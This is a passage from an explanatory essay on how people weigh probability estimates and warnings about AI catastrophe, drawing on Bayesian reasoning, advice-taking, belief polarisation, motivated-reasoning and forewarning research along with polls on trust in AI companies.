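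Karger also suggests that people's views on what to do might stay the same however researchers ask for their probabilities. If so, asking whether they support a particular law could be more informative than asking for their p(doom). Someone who would vote for the law whether she answers "2%" or "1 in 30 million" isn't basing her vote on either number.

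## When it is reasonable to discount another person's estimate

A listener who knows exactly what a speaker means by "a 10% chance" still has to decide how much to believe him. She can't check the figure herself, so she has to treat it as testimony, like a witness's account of an accident she didn't see.

### What a warning is worth

The value of testimony depends largely on how likely the speaker would be to give it if it were false. Suppose a listener puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, and a well-known researcher then warns her that the danger is real. She thinks there is a 90% chance he would say this if it were true and a 60% chance he would say it if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, so her estimate rises to about 1.5%. If she thought there was only a 10% chance he would say it if it were false, the ratio would be 9 and her estimate would rise to about 8%.

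| How she sees the speaker | Chance he warns if the danger is real | Chance he warns if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Her 1% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with nothing to gain | 90% | 10% | 9 | 8.3% |
| Careful, but enjoys the attention | 90% | 30% | 3 | 2.9% |
| Has raised many alarms before | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| Would warn whatever the facts | 90% | 90% | 1 | 1% |

She trusts all four speakers equally to notice a real danger. Her opinion of their motives and habits affects only how likely she thinks a false alarm is, but that alone makes one warning eight times as strong as another. Honest speakers can have a high false-alarm rate too. If people who already fear AI are more likely to become AI researchers, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect, many of them would warn the public in good faith whether or not there was a danger.

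A speaker may therefore gain less than he hopes by proving that he is sincere. Suppose the 60% is made up of a 10% chance that he would warn her without believing the warning and a 50% chance that he would be honestly mistaken. If she becomes certain that he means what he says, the ratio rises only from 1.5 to 1.8.

The last speaker's warning isn't evidence either way, so her estimate stays at 1%. She would have a reason to lower it only if she thought he was more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was. So learning that a speaker profits from alarm doesn't justify concluding that the danger is imaginary.

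Silence can also be evidence. If she expected the first speaker to comment on the danger and he didn't, the ratio would be 10/90 and her credence would fall to about 0.1%.

In practice, the listener has to guess all these percentages. She can look at what a speaker said about other dangers, but she can't observe how often he raises false alarms about superintelligent AI.

### How much weight people give to advice

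Psychologists study a simpler kind of testimony, in which one person gives another a number. A participant estimates something, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an adviser's estimate and may revise her own. The weight of advice is the fraction of the gap that she closes:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight a person gives to advice is 0 if she ignores the adviser's estimate and 1 if she adopts it. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion, which they attribute to people knowing their own reasons but not the adviser's.

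*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people and found that people gave advice an average weight of 39%. The weight was 32% when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. The paper compares these figures with a benchmark of 50%, because the average of two well-meant, independent estimates is usually more accurate than a single one.

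A listener who put the probability at 1% and heard an estimate of 10% would move to about 4.5% if she gave the advice average weight. Even advice from someone she considered a poor adviser would move her to 3.9%. These figures probably overstate the effect of a real warning. As Bailey and colleagues point out, researchers usually count people who move away from the advice as not having moved, which raises the average, and studies that found smaller effects may have gone unpublished. Most participants also received their advice by computer from an anonymous person who had no obvious reason to mislead them.

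People can be more open to advice when a question is uncertain. When they knew nothing useful about the adviser, they gave his advice a weight of 55% on subjective or uncertain matters and 35% on questions with a definite answer. Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, likewise found that people discounted advice less when the task was hard, or when the adviser was an expert rather than a novice. But this may not help a speaker whose listener feels sure of her own answer to an uncertain question. Someone who thinks killer AI belongs in films, for example, may be entirely confident of her low estimate.

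Whether she is making a mistake depends on how good the two estimates are. The 50% benchmark applies when the listener and the adviser know about the same amount. A listener who knows much less should move more than halfway toward the adviser's estimate. One experiment suggests that people give good advice too little weight. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, had 89 people watch a cloud of dots for half a second and judge which way it was moving. Participants then saw the judgment and confidence of one of seven computer-generated advisers before giving a final answer. They adjusted to how good the adviser was, but still gave their own judgment too much weight, even in a version where the researchers told them how accurate they and the adviser were. This hurt their performance most when the adviser was good.

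Those advisers had nothing to sell. But *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* points out that participants in such experiments also live in the outside world, where trusting people too much can turn out very badly. A habit of discounting advice might make someone slightly less accurate in a laboratory but protect her from a swindler elsewhere. That seems a fair defence of the habit, though it doesn't show that the habit gives the right answer about AI.

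Deferring to experts wouldn't necessarily raise someone's estimate. If they started at 1% and moved halfway towards the median AI expert in the forecasting tournament, who gave 3%, they would end up at 2%. Moving halfway towards the median superforecaster, who gave 0.38%, would lower their estimate to about 0.7%.

Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly, and that advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. Suppose someone who warns about AI predicts a particular disaster by a particular year and nothing happens. If his listener raises her estimate of his false-alarm rate from 10% to 30%, his next warning will raise her probability of the disaster he describes from 1% to 3% instead of 8%. He could protect his reputation by never predicting anything definite, but then she could not find out whether he was reliable.

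### How two reasonable people can move apart

Sometimes two people hear the same evidence and each becomes surer of what they already thought. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that this can happen even when both people follow Bayes' rule perfectly, though psychologists have often treated it as proof of bias.

They give the example of two spectators, Alice and Bob, who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is winning. Alice concludes that Smith is the stronger player because she thinks he is playing white, while Bob thinks Jones is playing white and concludes that Jones is stronger.

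The same thing can happen with scientific evidence. In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Both groups became more convinced of their own view. Jern and colleagues argue that this response could be reasonable if researchers lean towards the conclusions they already hold and each participant expects most experts to disagree with them.

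Alice, in this version, thinks there is an 80% chance that the death penalty deters crime, and an 80% chance that the experts believe it doesn't. If the experts are right, nine in ten of their studies will reach the true answer. If they are wrong, their bias offsets the evidence, and only half will. The chance of getting one study on each side, in a given order, is therefore 25% if the experts are wrong and 9% if they are right. Mixed results suggest that the experts are wrong, and since Alice expects them to disagree with her, she takes this mostly as evidence that she is right. Her credence rises from 80% to 88%. Bob starts at 20% and also thinks the experts probably disagree with him, so the same results lower his credence to 12%.

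This can easily happen in debates about AI. A worried listener may think that the industry wants to believe AI is safe, while a sceptic may think that the field is full of alarmists. After reading one frightening report and one reassuring one, each could take the mix as a sign that the view they think the field favours is wrong.

However, if two people agree about how the evidence came to exist and differ only in how likely they think the danger is, Bayes' rule requires them to revise their estimates in the same direction. For their estimates to move in opposite directions, they must also disagree about something else that affects the evidence, such as who is playing white or what the experts want to believe. When a debate about AI makes two people disagree more, the cause may be their different assumptions about the debaters.

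Jern and colleagues claim only that the results of the 1979 experiment can't rule out that people in it reasoned like Alice and Bob. To see whether anyone reasons this way, they ran an experiment with 417 people. Participants saw a chart of how common four diseases were, two from each of two classes, and judged which class a patient's disease belonged to. They then saw two test results that contradicted each other. For some participants, the chart made one result much more plausible than the other, so they should have become surer of their first judgment. When the researchers reminded them that the tests couldn't both be accurate and asked which one probably was, 43% did become surer, compared with 22% in a group whose two results cancelled out. Without the question, the most common reaction among people who should have become surer was to become less sure (40%). Jern and colleagues call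 these results "qualified support" for their account.

Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that standard Bayesian assumptions still rule out polarisation that a person can predict. Before Alice sees the two studies, she has about a 30% chance of finding that both support deterrence, which would raise her confidence to 96%. She has a 40% chance of mixed results, which would raise it to 88%, and a 30% chance that both studies go against her view, which would lower it to 54%. The average of these, weighted by their chances, is the 80% she started with. So a sceptic who knows before a debate that it will make her more sceptical violates the standard assumptions, because she should already be more sceptical. Dorst thinks people do polarise predictably, but he would rather change those assumptions than call all these people irrational.

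### Arguments with many steps

A speaker can ask for less trust by showing how he reached his number. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the case for concern into six premises about what will happen by 2070. Roughly, they are:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan, and that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion.
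2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems with the right goals than systems that only look attractive.
4. Some of the systems with the wrong goals will seek power and do great damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until humanity has permanently lost control.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe.

A reader estimates the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the estimates to get the probability of the whole sequence. Six premises at 80% each give 26%, and six at 60% give less than 5%, so someone can think every step more likely than not and still consider the conclusion improbable. Carlsmith's overall estimate was above 10%. Six premises at about 68% each would give 10%.

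Eliezer Yudkowsky has complained that multiplying the probabilities of separate premises pushes estimates down whatever the truth is. Carlsmith acknowledges the worry, writing that people may be reluctant to call any premise nearly certain, so each extra premise tends to lower the total. Suppose a reader is 80% sure of a claim, and somebody splits it into two steps. To be consistent, she should give each step about 89%. If she says 80% both times because that feels like a confident answer, her total falls to 64%, although she has learned nothing new about the claim.

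The writer partly decides how many steps an argument has. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) discusses closely related ideas but includes a claim that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training. A reader who estimated the probability of that claim separately would multiply by one more number below 1.

The method can understate the risk in other ways. A reader estimating the fifth premise is supposed to assume that very capable AI systems are already seeking power and have already done great damage. If she pictures today's chatbots instead, her estimate will be too low. Carlsmith also points out that a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, which makes his estimates lower bounds.

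Sceptics reply that long arguments about the future usually fail, often at a point that nobody had written down. An author can list only the steps he has thought of. If the catastrophe also depends on an unlisted condition, such as nobody inventing a good countermeasure in time, then multiplying the probabilities of the listed steps gives too high an estimate. The sceptical forecasters in the adversarial collaboration distrusted theory for much this reason. But to support their claim, sceptics would need a fair count of how such arguments have turned out, not just a collection of famous failures. Unforeseen events can also make catastrophe more likely.

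A reader can check her estimates by applying the same method to the opposite outcome. She lists six things that would all have to go right for humanity to keep control, and estimates each in turn. If she gives 80% to every step in both lists, she gets a 26% chance of catastrophe and a 26% chance of avoiding it. These should add up to 100%, so either some of her estimates are too low or one of the lists includes an unnecessary step. A person making a probability argument can therefore make an outcome look less likely by choosing to break that one into steps.

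Despite these faults, a listener can find where she disagrees more easily with six numbers than with one. If she accepts 68% for each of five premises but gives the third only 20%, her total is about 3%, and she and the speaker know they should discuss how hard it is to give an AI the right goals. Carlsmith says he offers probabilities partly to make disagreement productive in this way.

### When experts agree, and when they don't

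Most people will never work through six premises, so it may be more practical to tell them what experts think. Climate campaigners often say that about 97% of climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet. This is strong evidence for anyone who thinks scientists would be very unlikely to agree so widely on something false, but weaker for someone who thinks scientists copy one another or that their funding depends on agreeing. *Rational Irrationality* uses Bayesian networks like those of Jern and colleagues to look for the factors that polarise beliefs about climate change, and trust in scientists is an obvious candidate.

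The strategy doesn't carry over well to AI because experts don't agree on a number. The median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%, so a campaigner can truthfully say that half of them put the risk at 5% or more, and an opponent can say that half put it at 5% or less. Either statement might raise the estimate of someone who starts at 1%. It might also lower the estimate of someone who starts above 5%, which may have happened in AI Impacts' poll.

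An open letter avoids the disagreement by including only people who agree, but it gives a count, whereas the climate message gives a proportion. Hundreds of signatures could represent most of a field or a small part of it, so a listener who doesn't know how many experts declined to sign can't tell how surprising the letter is.

A joint warning is also weaker evidence when the signatories didn't form their views independently. Suppose ten experts each give a warning with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If their judgments are independent, the ratios multiply to about 58, and a listener who starts at 1% should move to 37%. If the same book persuaded all ten, their warnings count for little more than one, and she should move to only slightly above 1.5%. Real experts are somewhere in between, since they read the same papers but also question them.

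### Why some people rejected the 2023 statement

When researchers put the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk to the US public, 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed. The researchers then asked a new sample to explain their answers. This time 31.2% disagreed, and their explanations fell into these groups (one person could give several):

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
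|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The most common objection was to the ranking, and it was prompted by the sentence's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Many people answered that those were more serious, or named something the sentence had left out, especially climate change. Among the younger half of those who disagreed, 43.3% mentioned other priorities, compared with 27.8% of the older half. Some of these people might well support action on AI if they weren't asked to rank it beside nuclear war. Only about 7% of the whole sample said they rejected the sentence because AI wouldn't cause extinction.

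People who said that AI wasn't a threat yet often treated this as a complete answer. It is complete only if AI won't become dangerous soon, or if there will be time to respond when it does. A speaker who responds by repeating his probability overlooks that they may disagree with him about how much warning they will get.

Distrust of the signatories isn't among the listed reasons, even though the list includes a reason that only two people gave. This suggests that people who reject the sentence aren't mainly discounting the messengers, but only weakly, because people don't always know why they believe things and may give a respectable reason when asked. One reader of the results suspected that people really ask themselves whether others like them are worried, and that they see AI risk as a concern of nerdy white men. The researchers replied that women in their surveys were more likely than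 men to expect harm from AI and to support regulating it, which doesn't fit that theory well. They added that an experiment with different messengers would be fairly easy to run.

### Warnings from the companies that build AI

Some signers of the statement, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, run AI companies. A company head who says that his product could kill everyone might seem unusually credible, since he is speaking against his own interest. Cigarette manufacturers had strong reasons not to say that smoking kills, so people could believe one who admitted it.

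In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, disputes that such warnings are against the companies' interest. He argues that companies seeking enormous valuations have to be selling enormously powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilisation. People can infer that a technology capable of that could also handle ordinary office work. He was responding partly to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and who insisted that this was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio answers that even if the risk is real, the warning can work as advertising, whether or not anyone intends it to.

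If he is right, company leaders might well warn of catastrophe even if there were no danger, so a listener should give their warnings little weight. But his commentary only proposes a motive. He doesn't show that talk of extinction brings in customers or investors, and a frightened public may demand laws that cost the companies money. The television advertisements he studied promoted efficiency and empowerment, which suggests that the marketing departments think those themes sell better than talk of extinction.

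His argument gives a listener reason to discount Altman, less reason to discount someone who has just left the industry, and less still to discount an academic with no shares in it. It also doesn't make reassurances from the companies more believable, since the companies have an obvious interest in persuading governments and customers that their products are safe.

Most American adults have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 45% trusted them not at all, 29% "not so much", 21% somewhat and 3% a lot. An earlier Quinnipiac poll, described in The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, found that only 5% thought the organisations driving AI development represented their interests.

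Many people who distrust the leaders of AI companies still worry about AI. In the September poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, so at least 47% must have been both. Some of them may have heard the warnings from someone else. For others, the distrust may itself be a reason for concern, because a dangerous technology is more worrying when the people building it seem dishonest.

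The poll can't show which of these explanations is right, and people can be concerned that something could happen but not think it likely. But it suggests that a listener can ignore what company leaders say about the risk without dismissing the risk. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

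## Whether people resist evidence that threatens their group's position

A listener can understand a speaker's probability estimate, have no particular reason to distrust him, and still resist the estimate because she would prefer it to be false. This is called motivated reasoning. A speaker whose warning has failed may find this explanation tempting because it blames the audience.

The best-known version of the idea concerns groups, and Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) call it identity-protective cognition in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. An ordinary citizen's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, so she loses nothing if it is wrong. But if her friends and colleagues treat that opinion as a sign of loyalty, she may lose a great deal by disagreeing with them. Sharing her group's view can therefore benefit her, but if everyone does this, their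 society may never agree about the dangers it faces.

### Motives and priors

People with no such motive can behave in much the same way. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that a certain safety test for AI works, and a new study reports that it doesn't. She thinks half of such studies are sound and report the truth, while the other half are so flawed that they are equally likely to report either result. By Bayes' rule, she should think there is only a 17% chance that this study is sound. If it had used the same methods and reported that the test works, she should have put that chance at 64%.

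She has no stake in the answer, though anyone watching would accuse her of a double standard. She also takes the study into account, which should lower her confidence in the test from 90% to 75%. If she were protecting a belief she wanted to keep, her confidence would fall by less. To tell these two cases apart, a researcher has to know what she believed beforehand and how reliable she thinks such studies are.

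In many experiments, researchers randomly assign people to read evidence that either suits their party or doesn't, and find that they judge unwelcome evidence more harshly. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand point out in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020) that these experiments can't show whether people object to a finding because they dislike it or because they think it unlikely. Democrats and Republicans start with different beliefs about guns and the climate, so a finding that is unwelcome to a party's supporters usually surprises them too.

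### The gun-control table

Kahan and colleagues' experiment partly avoids the problem because they asked people what a table of figures showed, not whether they believed it. Some of their 1,111 American participants read that the table came from a trial of a skin cream. Others read that it compared cities that had banned concealed handguns with cities that hadn't. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of such a table:

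| | Crime went up | Crime went down |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without it | 107 | 21 |

In one version of a table used by Kahan and colleagues, crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control (223 of 298) and 84% of those without it (107 of 128), so the cities with gun control did better. Many people conclude that gun control makes crime worse because 223 is more than 107. Kahan and colleagues could reverse the correct answer by swapping the column headings, without changing the numbers.

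Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. When it was about skin cream, people who scored well on a numeracy test did better, and their politics made no difference. When it was about guns, numeracy helped mainly if the correct answer suited a person's politics. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points.

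Kahan and colleagues attribute this to when people check their work. The table is designed so that a hasty reading gives the wrong answer. A numerate person who dislikes that answer looks again and finds the mistake, while one who likes it stops there. If they are right, teaching people statistics might make them disagree more. But the claim about numeracy rests entirely on the 20-point difference between the two gaps, which had a margin of error of 16 points.

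Persson and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*. They preregistered the study, meaning they published their plan before collecting the data, so they couldn't later choose an analysis that favored the result they wanted. The replication did not reproduce the numeracy finding, according to *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow* by Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues (2021), three of whom had worked on the replication. Others describe the replication's results as mixed.

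Two of the original researchers, Kahan and Peters, had blamed earlier failures to replicate the result on small and unrepresentative samples. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) therefore tested 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel, which one of the original researchers had confirmed was good enough. Across gun control and four other divisive topics, numeracy helped people by the same amount whether or not the correct answer suited their politics. On gun control, the political gap was 19 points among the less numerate and 2 points among the more numerate. This is the reverse of the original pattern, though the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

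The political gap has held up much better than the claim about numeracy. In Stagnaro and colleagues' experiment, people were 9.3 points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. Strömbäck and colleagues, with about 1,200 Swedes, found gaps of 13 points on gender quotas and 14 on refugees and crime. More numerate people showed a smaller gap on refugees but a larger one on quotas. Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, also found a political gap, regardless of numeracy.

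Stagnaro and colleagues could also partly separate motives from priors, because they accounted for what people already believed about each topic. After that adjustment, people were still 8 points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics, and 6 points more likely when it suited their beliefs. So some kind of motive probably affects people's answers, though the 8 points may still include some effect of prior belief, since a survey measures beliefs only roughly. Relying on a prior is also reasonable here, because a surprising answer is a good reason to check one's sums.

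A gap of this size is also modest compared with the share of people who find the table confusing. Few people have strong feelings about skin cream, yet in the original experiment even the more numerate half of participants got that version wrong slightly more than half the time.

As a possible remedy, Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, had people consider competing interpretations of the data before answering. More numerate people were then better than less numerate ones at choosing a correct answer that contradicted their beliefs. Someone presenting a worrying test of an AI system could likewise set out the rival explanations and ask listeners to compare them, though nobody has shown that this works for AI risk.

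### Whether evidence backfires

Advocates sometimes worry that evidence will push people further away. *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) made this "backfire effect" famous. Students read mock news articles about American politics, one of which suggested that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. For some readers, the article also reported that inspectors had found no stockpiles. Conservatives who read this correction were more likely to believe that Iraq had had the weapons than conservatives who didn't. In a second study, this result did not recur among conservatives in general, but a correction about tax cuts did backfire.

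The samples were small and every participant was a student. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people, choosing issues where they thought backfire was most likely. None of the corrections backfired. People generally moved towards the facts, even when the facts embarrassed a politician on their own side.

The two pairs of researchers later worked together on *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* and found that Donald Trump's supporters held more accurate beliefs after reading corrections of his claims, but didn't think less of him. Anyone who looked only at their support for Trump would have thought the corrections had failed.

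A person can lower their estimate after reading an argument for AI risk even if the argument didn't backfire. Some of the people who did so in AI Impacts' poll were probably just imprecise with the slider. To show that an argument backfires, researchers would have to find that people who read it give lower estimates on average than similar people who didn't.

### Persuasion that leaves the gap

Political disagreements can last even if people seldom move away from evidence. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock argues from many survey experiments that when groups that disagree receive the same information, they tend to move in the same direction by similar small amounts, so the gap between them persists.

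Suppose one group puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and another at 60%. Both hear the same talk, and each group's estimate rises by 3 points, to 13% and 63%. The groups are still 50 points apart, so a commentator who compares them afterwards might conclude that nobody listened, even though the talk persuaded both groups.

The gap could grow without anybody being biased. Under Bayes' rule, evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.34 raises an estimate of 10% to 13%. If the second group gave the evidence the same weight, its estimate would rise from 60% to about 67%, and the gap would grow from 50 points to 54.

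Under Bayes' rule, two groups' beliefs can also move in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence if the groups disagree about how it was produced, but Coppock found little sign of this. He and Andrew Guess reran the 1979 death-penalty experiment, but randomly assigned people to read different combinations of studies. They found no group whose beliefs moved away from the evidence.

The finding that different groups move in the same direction applies to people who receive the same information. In the adversarial collaboration on AI, the two groups' medians moved in opposite directions, but the groups received different information, since each was hearing mainly from the other and watching the news.

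Liberals and conservatives also differ little in how far evidence moves them. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether conservatives are more rigid, both sides are equally rigid, or people at the political extremes are more rigid. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together scholars who had published in favour of each view. They considered 44 ways of measuring rigidity, and the only one they all accepted was how far people change their beliefs in response to evidence.

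Across two studies, 6,181 Americans rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100, read evidence for each one, then rated the statements again. One statement was that the US economy performs better under Democratic presidents, and its counterpart was that state economies perform better under Republican governors. Depending on the statement, 54–68% of people moved towards the evidence and 11–25% moved away. Liberals moved an average of 20 points in the first study and 15 in the second, and conservatives moved 18 and 13. People with more extreme views moved only a point or two less than moderates.

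These shifts are much larger than any that arguments for AI risk have produced, but they probably overstate how easily people change their minds about politics. Every participant read supporting evidence and there was no comparison group, so some may have raised their ratings because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

The collaborators agreed on the size of the effects but not on what they meant. They expected scholars who think conservatives are more rigid to take the small differences as support for their view, and scholars who think both sides are alike to point to how small the differences were. These scholars could be engaging in motivated reasoning, or they could be interpreting an ambiguous result in light of what else they know.

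### Whether AI has become a party issue

Party loyalty could explain why people dismiss AI risk only if the parties had taken opposing positions on it. Kahan and colleagues stress that such splits are rare. Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections or whether mobile phone radiation is harmful, and people generally accept the best evidence on subjects like these.

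In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) studied why AI had not become a strongly divisive political issue. In October and November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a fictitious politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about how AI and automation would affect jobs and the economy, and the rest read none.

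Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The optimistic statement mainly affected people who had been pessimistic. The pessimistic one made people more likely to mention job losses, mostly if they had been optimistic. People who accepted only what suited them would have shown the opposite pattern, although those who already agreed with a statement also could not shift as far towards it. The effects didn't differ significantly between left and right or between countries.

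None of the statements significantly increased people's willingness to sign a petition. About 45% of those who read no statement said they would sign one of three petitions on AI and automation. The optimistic and balanced statements each lowered that share by about 3 percentage points, and the pessimistic one made no significant difference. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared.

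Battiston and colleagues think politicians have little reason to campaign on an issue that doesn't divide voters, particularly while nobody knows who will gain or lose from AI. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and it is about jobs, not catastrophe. They used a fictitious politician so that participants wouldn't mistake the statement for a real leader's speech. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen if a real party leader called worrying about AI disloyal.

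More recent polling suggests that at least one AI safety policy has support in both American parties. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards. Even if the remaining 14% all belonged to one party, and that party's supporters made up 30% of adults, just over half of them would still be in favour. This could change quickly if the parties took opposing sides, but for now party loyalty doesn't explain much of the public's indifference.

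### Loyalties other than party

Professional and community loyalties may matter more than party in arguments about AI. This is conjecture, since nobody seems to have tested it on AI in the way that Kahan and colleagues tested gun control. Some groups that might have such loyalties are:

| Group | Conclusion its members might welcome | What they might lose by rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers at AI companies | The risk is manageable | Pride in their work, and perhaps the job |
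| AI safety researchers | The risk is high | Standing among colleagues and a reason for their work |
| Developers who release AI models openly | Restrictions are unnecessary | Freedom to publish |
| Researchers who study AI's present harms | Talk of extinction is a distraction | Attention and funding for their own subject |

The groups are less uniform than they look in the table. Some heads of AI companies signed the statement on extinction risk, so an engineer at one of those companies might fit in better by being worried.

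Kahan and colleagues' reasoning also applies less well to these people than to ordinary citizens. A voter can be wrong about the climate without suffering for her mistake, because her opinion changes nothing, but an engineer who decides whether to release an AI model can affect the outcome. He has more reason to get the answer right, but he also has more to lose from an unwelcome answer, because he might feel obliged to resign.

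The little evidence about such loyalties fits more than one explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that a high p(doom) signals commitment within the AI safety community, but they don't show that anyone raises their estimate for this reason. The forecasters in the adversarial collaboration who expected to follow their peers might have been protecting their place in a group or trusting those peers' judgment.

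An experiment could help to separate these explanations. Researchers could give engineers and safety researchers the same table about whether a training method makes AI systems more deceptive, for example, and swap the headings for half of each group. They could also tell a random half of the participants that their colleagues would see their answers. If people are protecting their standing, the gap between the two professions' answers should be wider among participants who expect their colleagues to see them. Prior beliefs couldn't explain that difference, because participants who expected an audience would have started with the same beliefs, on average, as those who didn't.

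## How a sense of being argued against affects belief change

A listener with no group loyalty at stake may still resist when she notices that somebody is trying to change her mind. She may wonder about his motive, feel that he is making a decision that belongs to her, or regard him as an opponent, so that agreeing with him would mean losing. People tend to call all three reactions "getting defensive", but each can happen without the others. A friend who says "I'd like to talk you into worrying about AI, but ignore me if you like" has announced his intention without ordering her about or starting a fight. Someone who writes in a leaflet that she must support a ban on advanced AI is ordering her about, though she has no quarrel with him.

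### Recognising an attempt to persuade

In 1994 the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright introduced the term persuasion knowledge for people's beliefs about how and why others try to influence them. They argued that recognising a tactic changes its meaning. For example, a customer enjoys a shop assistant's compliment on a jacket until she remembers that he earns commission, and then she starts judging him as well as the jacket.

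People need some spare attention to notice that someone is trying to persuade them. Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani found in 2000 that distracted customers were less likely than onlookers to recognize a salesperson's flattery as a sales tactic, unless the motive was obvious.

*Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis, pooled earlier studies, most of which found that persuasion knowledge gives people a worse opinion of what the marketer did, though the results varied considerably. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues pooled 61 papers on labels that disclose sponsored content. The labels made readers more alert to persuasion and more resistant to it, and lowered their opinion of the brand and the source. Some of this reaction is reasonable, because a speaker's motives affect how much their word is worth as evidence.

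### What a warning does

Experiments on forewarning are closer to an argument about AI. Participants hear a case against something they believe, and some are told beforehand that it is coming. *Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) pooled these experiments and found that, in 17 studies, a warning reduced persuasion by 0.38 of a standard deviation. That means about 65% of warned participants were less persuaded than the average participant who wasn't warned.

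The message still had some effect on people who had been warned. In seven studies, they were 0.21 of a standard deviation closer to the speaker's position than people who had received neither a warning nor a message.

The average hides large differences between situations:

| Situation | Studies | Effect of the warning on persuasion, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 17 | −0.38 |
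| The topic has immediate consequences for the listener | 6 | −0.92 |
| The topic has few immediate consequences | 6 | −0.01 |
| The listener writes down her thoughts before the message | 3 | −0.64 |
| The listener does a distracting task before the message | 3 | +0.20 (could be chance) |

In one of these studies, Petty and Cacioppo (1979) told college students about a new university policy. When the policy would take effect soon, a warning reduced persuasion by 1.32 standard deviations. When it was years away, the reduction was 0.17, which could be due to chance. The students presumably used the warning to prepare objections, but only if the policy would affect them. That would explain why a distracting task removes the effect and why writing down one's thoughts seems to increase it.

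In two of the three studies in which participants wrote down their thoughts, people who were warned and then heard the message ended up further from the speaker's position than people who heard no message. Researchers seldom find a real backfire effect like this, and the two studies had only 165 participants between them.

Warning an audience only that a speaker intended to persuade them reduced persuasion by 0.45, and warning them only of the topic and the speaker's position reduced it by 0.42. So a speaker gains little by hiding his intention if the audience already knows what he is going to say, as it does when the talk's title includes "AI" and "extinction". Resistance may depend more on whether the audience thinks the subject affects it now. An engineer who might lose his job under a proposed law has much more reason to prepare a defence than someone who regards AI catastrophe as a remote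 worry.

People who were warned that someone would try to persuade them often moved towards the speaker's position before hearing the message. Across 20 studies, the shift was 0.37 of a standard deviation. It averaged 0.71 when people expected an expert, and almost disappeared (0.08) if the researchers cancelled the message. Wood and Quinn think people were protecting themselves from looking gullible, because someone who already half agrees can't be persuaded. If the same happens with arguments about AI, a survey taken just before a famous expert speaks would overstate how much the audience originally agreed with him and understate how much he changed its views.

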